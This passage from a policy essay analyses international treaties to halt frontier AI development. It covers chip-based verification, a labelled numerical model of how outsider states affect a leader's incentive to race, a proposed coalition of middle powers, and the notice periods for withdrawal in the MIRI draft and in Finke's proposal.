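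The example's threshold for *q* also depends on the assumption that losing is as bad as a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that most governments would rather live under a rival's dominance than die. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 0.74 to about 0.68. A government that could tolerate defeat is readier to start a race because it has less to fear from one.

Aarne and Petrie also compare two uses for their hardware. If the chips only report what they do, a state that catches its rival cheating can start racing at once, which keeps *q* close to one half. If the chips enforce the rules, cheating is harder, but a state that got around the locks could race while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on reporting to be more stable in most cases.

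The draft treaties say little about third countries, apart from a remark on how countries might come to trust the hardware. The two blocs could each supply a security processor, so that neither could hide a back door from the other. Other countries could then trust the chips too, if they trusted the two blocs not to collude. India might not trust them, having watched Washington and Moscow enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

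### Adding an outsider to the model

The following extension to a third state is an illustration with invented numbers and is not from Aarne and Petrie's paper. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to each member, winning a race is worth 1.4, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. Racing carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, one member, the leader, wins the race 80 percent of the time, and the other, the follower, wins the remaining 20 percent.

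Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.4 = 0.896 to the leader, so it prefers the agreement, which is worth 1 if there is no outsider. Let *r* be the chance that an outsider overtakes the members or causes a catastrophe while they hold back, leaving both members with 0. The agreement is then worth 1 − *r*, and the leader stays only while *r* is below about 10 percent. Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.224 to the follower, so it would stay until *r* reached about 78 percent.

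The leader is therefore much more likely to quit over an outsider, because racing is a good alternative for it. But the calculation assumes that a racing leader never loses to the outsider. Let *s* be the chance that the outsider also ruins the race for both members. Racing is then worth 0.896(1 − *s*) to the leader, so it has less reason to quit.

| Chance that the outsider prevails despite a race (*s*) | Highest risk the leader accepts under the agreement | Highest risk the follower accepts |
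|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 78% |
| 5% | 15% | 79% |
| 10% | 19% | 80% |
| 20% | 28% | 82% |

If the outsider is equally dangerous whether or not the members race, the leader should keep the agreement, however large the danger. An American official who wants to quit because of India's progress would have to show that racing would make India less likely to prevail, and by enough to justify the risks of a race with China. It might, since a faster leader is harder to catch, but India's progress alone does not prove it.

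Enforcement helps only if it is fairly safe. Suppose protective actions cut the outsider's chance from 15 percent to 5 percent but risk a war, which is also worth 0. With *s* at zero, the leader would stay in the agreement only if the risk of war was below about 6 percent. Concessions from the follower could also help keep the leader in the agreement, without bombing. If they raised the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 1.1, the leader would accept a risk of up to 19 percent from the outsider.

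These results depend heavily on guesses. A leading state that put its chance of winning at 90 percent instead of 80 percent would value racing at 1.008 and refuse the agreement even if there were no outsider. Leaders of such states tend to be confident, so persuading Washington that its lead is less secure than it believes might do more for an agreement than weakening any outsider.

### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

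In late 2025 Alex Amadori and colleagues, linked to the London campaign group ControlAI, proposed that middle powers begin an agreement without the United States or China. Members would give up dangerous AI research, check one another's compliance and use trade restrictions against any country that continued it, including the superpowers. As more countries joined, the pressure would grow until the two superpowers preferred to join as well.

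This would make the two most capable AI powers the outsiders. Middle powers alone are far from forming a minimal coalition, because their own restraint would hardly slow the race. They would have to rely on leverage, which some of them have. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and Japan makes many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories need.

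But their leverage would be weaker against China than against the United States. China already does without ASML's most advanced machines, because the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell them there. A new embargo would therefore hurt mainly American companies, and Washington would see it as helping China. The coalition would need another way to press China, such as closing its markets to Chinese goods, which would be expensive for economies that trade heavily with China.

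Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who writes about AI and middle powers, is skeptical of plans that rely on middle powers to constrain the superpowers. He thinks these countries have less leverage than they believe and would do better to secure access to the best American systems. Many of them depend on the United States for defense as well as AI. Washington could offer one member of a coalition an exemption and threaten another with tariffs until the coalition broke up. The State Department's draft letter of August 2026, which told partners that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and rival initiatives, shows that American officials are willing to use such pressure.

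Amadori and colleagues' analysis of an AI race suggests an answer to the objection that Washington could lure members away one by one. A middle power that sides with a superpower is betting that the superpower will win without a devastating war, keep control of its own AI and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. A government that accepts this reasoning should turn down an American offer, because it could not hold Washington to any promise once Washington had superintelligence.

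The reply works only for governments that already expect superintelligence to arrive soon and be decisive. A government that sees AI as an important industry, which is how most of them talk about it, would take the exemption. Leicht's doubts are justified for now. A serious accident could change this, and a coalition of middle powers might then matter most by putting pressure on two superpowers that were already considering a halt. The same countries control the supplies that the MIRI draft depends on, so they could demand seats on its Council in return for cooperating.

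### How an agreement would end

A rising power has particular reason to ask how long a halt will last, since it would be giving up growth it expects. The MIRI draft has no end date. Its drafters suggest that world leaders might lift the restrictions once researchers had spent several years successfully solving AI control problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. But permanently relaxing the training limits would need the whole Council's consent, so either superpower could prolong the halt after everyone else thought it safe to resume.

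In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, Finke (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China sign a treaty while some states with less but still significant AI capability stay out. He also assumes that the signatories cannot switch off one another's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations. None of the arms control and environmental agreements he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for a single state leaving early.

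Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, ranked in this order: a condition should accurately reflect whether the danger has passed, leave states enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify and have some precedent. These standards conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify and familiar from other treaties, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it or resent its power.

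He recommends a combination in which the limit would hold for a fixed period while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing it. Members would then raise the limit in steps. This is more attractive to a rising power than an indefinite halt, if that power has a say in the new organization. It would also have an incentive to wait to see the conditions before joining.

States outside the treaty matter most to the rules on early withdrawal. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, acquiring enough chips for a training run at the limit and starting to build a data center. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so he recommends four months' notice, which would let members resume work before the outsider caught up. Only about a quarter of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have shorter notice periods. The MIRI draft requires twelve months'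 notice, during which the departing state must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters.

Each period has a serious drawback. Under the MIRI draft, a member that saw an outsider catching up could not lawfully respond in time, and would end up weaker than if it had never joined. A state that foresaw this might refuse to sign, or sign and later break the agreement. Under Finke's rule a member could respond in time, but the United States could also use a minor scare about India as a pretext to resume its race with China at four months' notice. Finke says his four-month figure assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. If they could monitor chips worldwide, they could accept a longer period.

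The London Naval Treaty of 1930 suggests a way to avoid this choice. If an outsider passed an agreed threshold, all the members could raise their training limit by the same amount and keep their inspections. This would be safer than a withdrawal, which would end both the limit and the inspections. It would suit governments that fear being overtaken more than they fear the technology, but not the MIRI drafters, who believe that a higher limit might be enough to kill everyone.

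Members could still have grounds to leave a treaty that does not mention outsiders. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could be such a change. Discussing outsiders at length in the treaty would weaken that argument by showing that the parties had foreseen the danger. The parties would do better to agree in advance on how much progress by an outsider justifies leaving, and on who decides whether an outsider has made that much.
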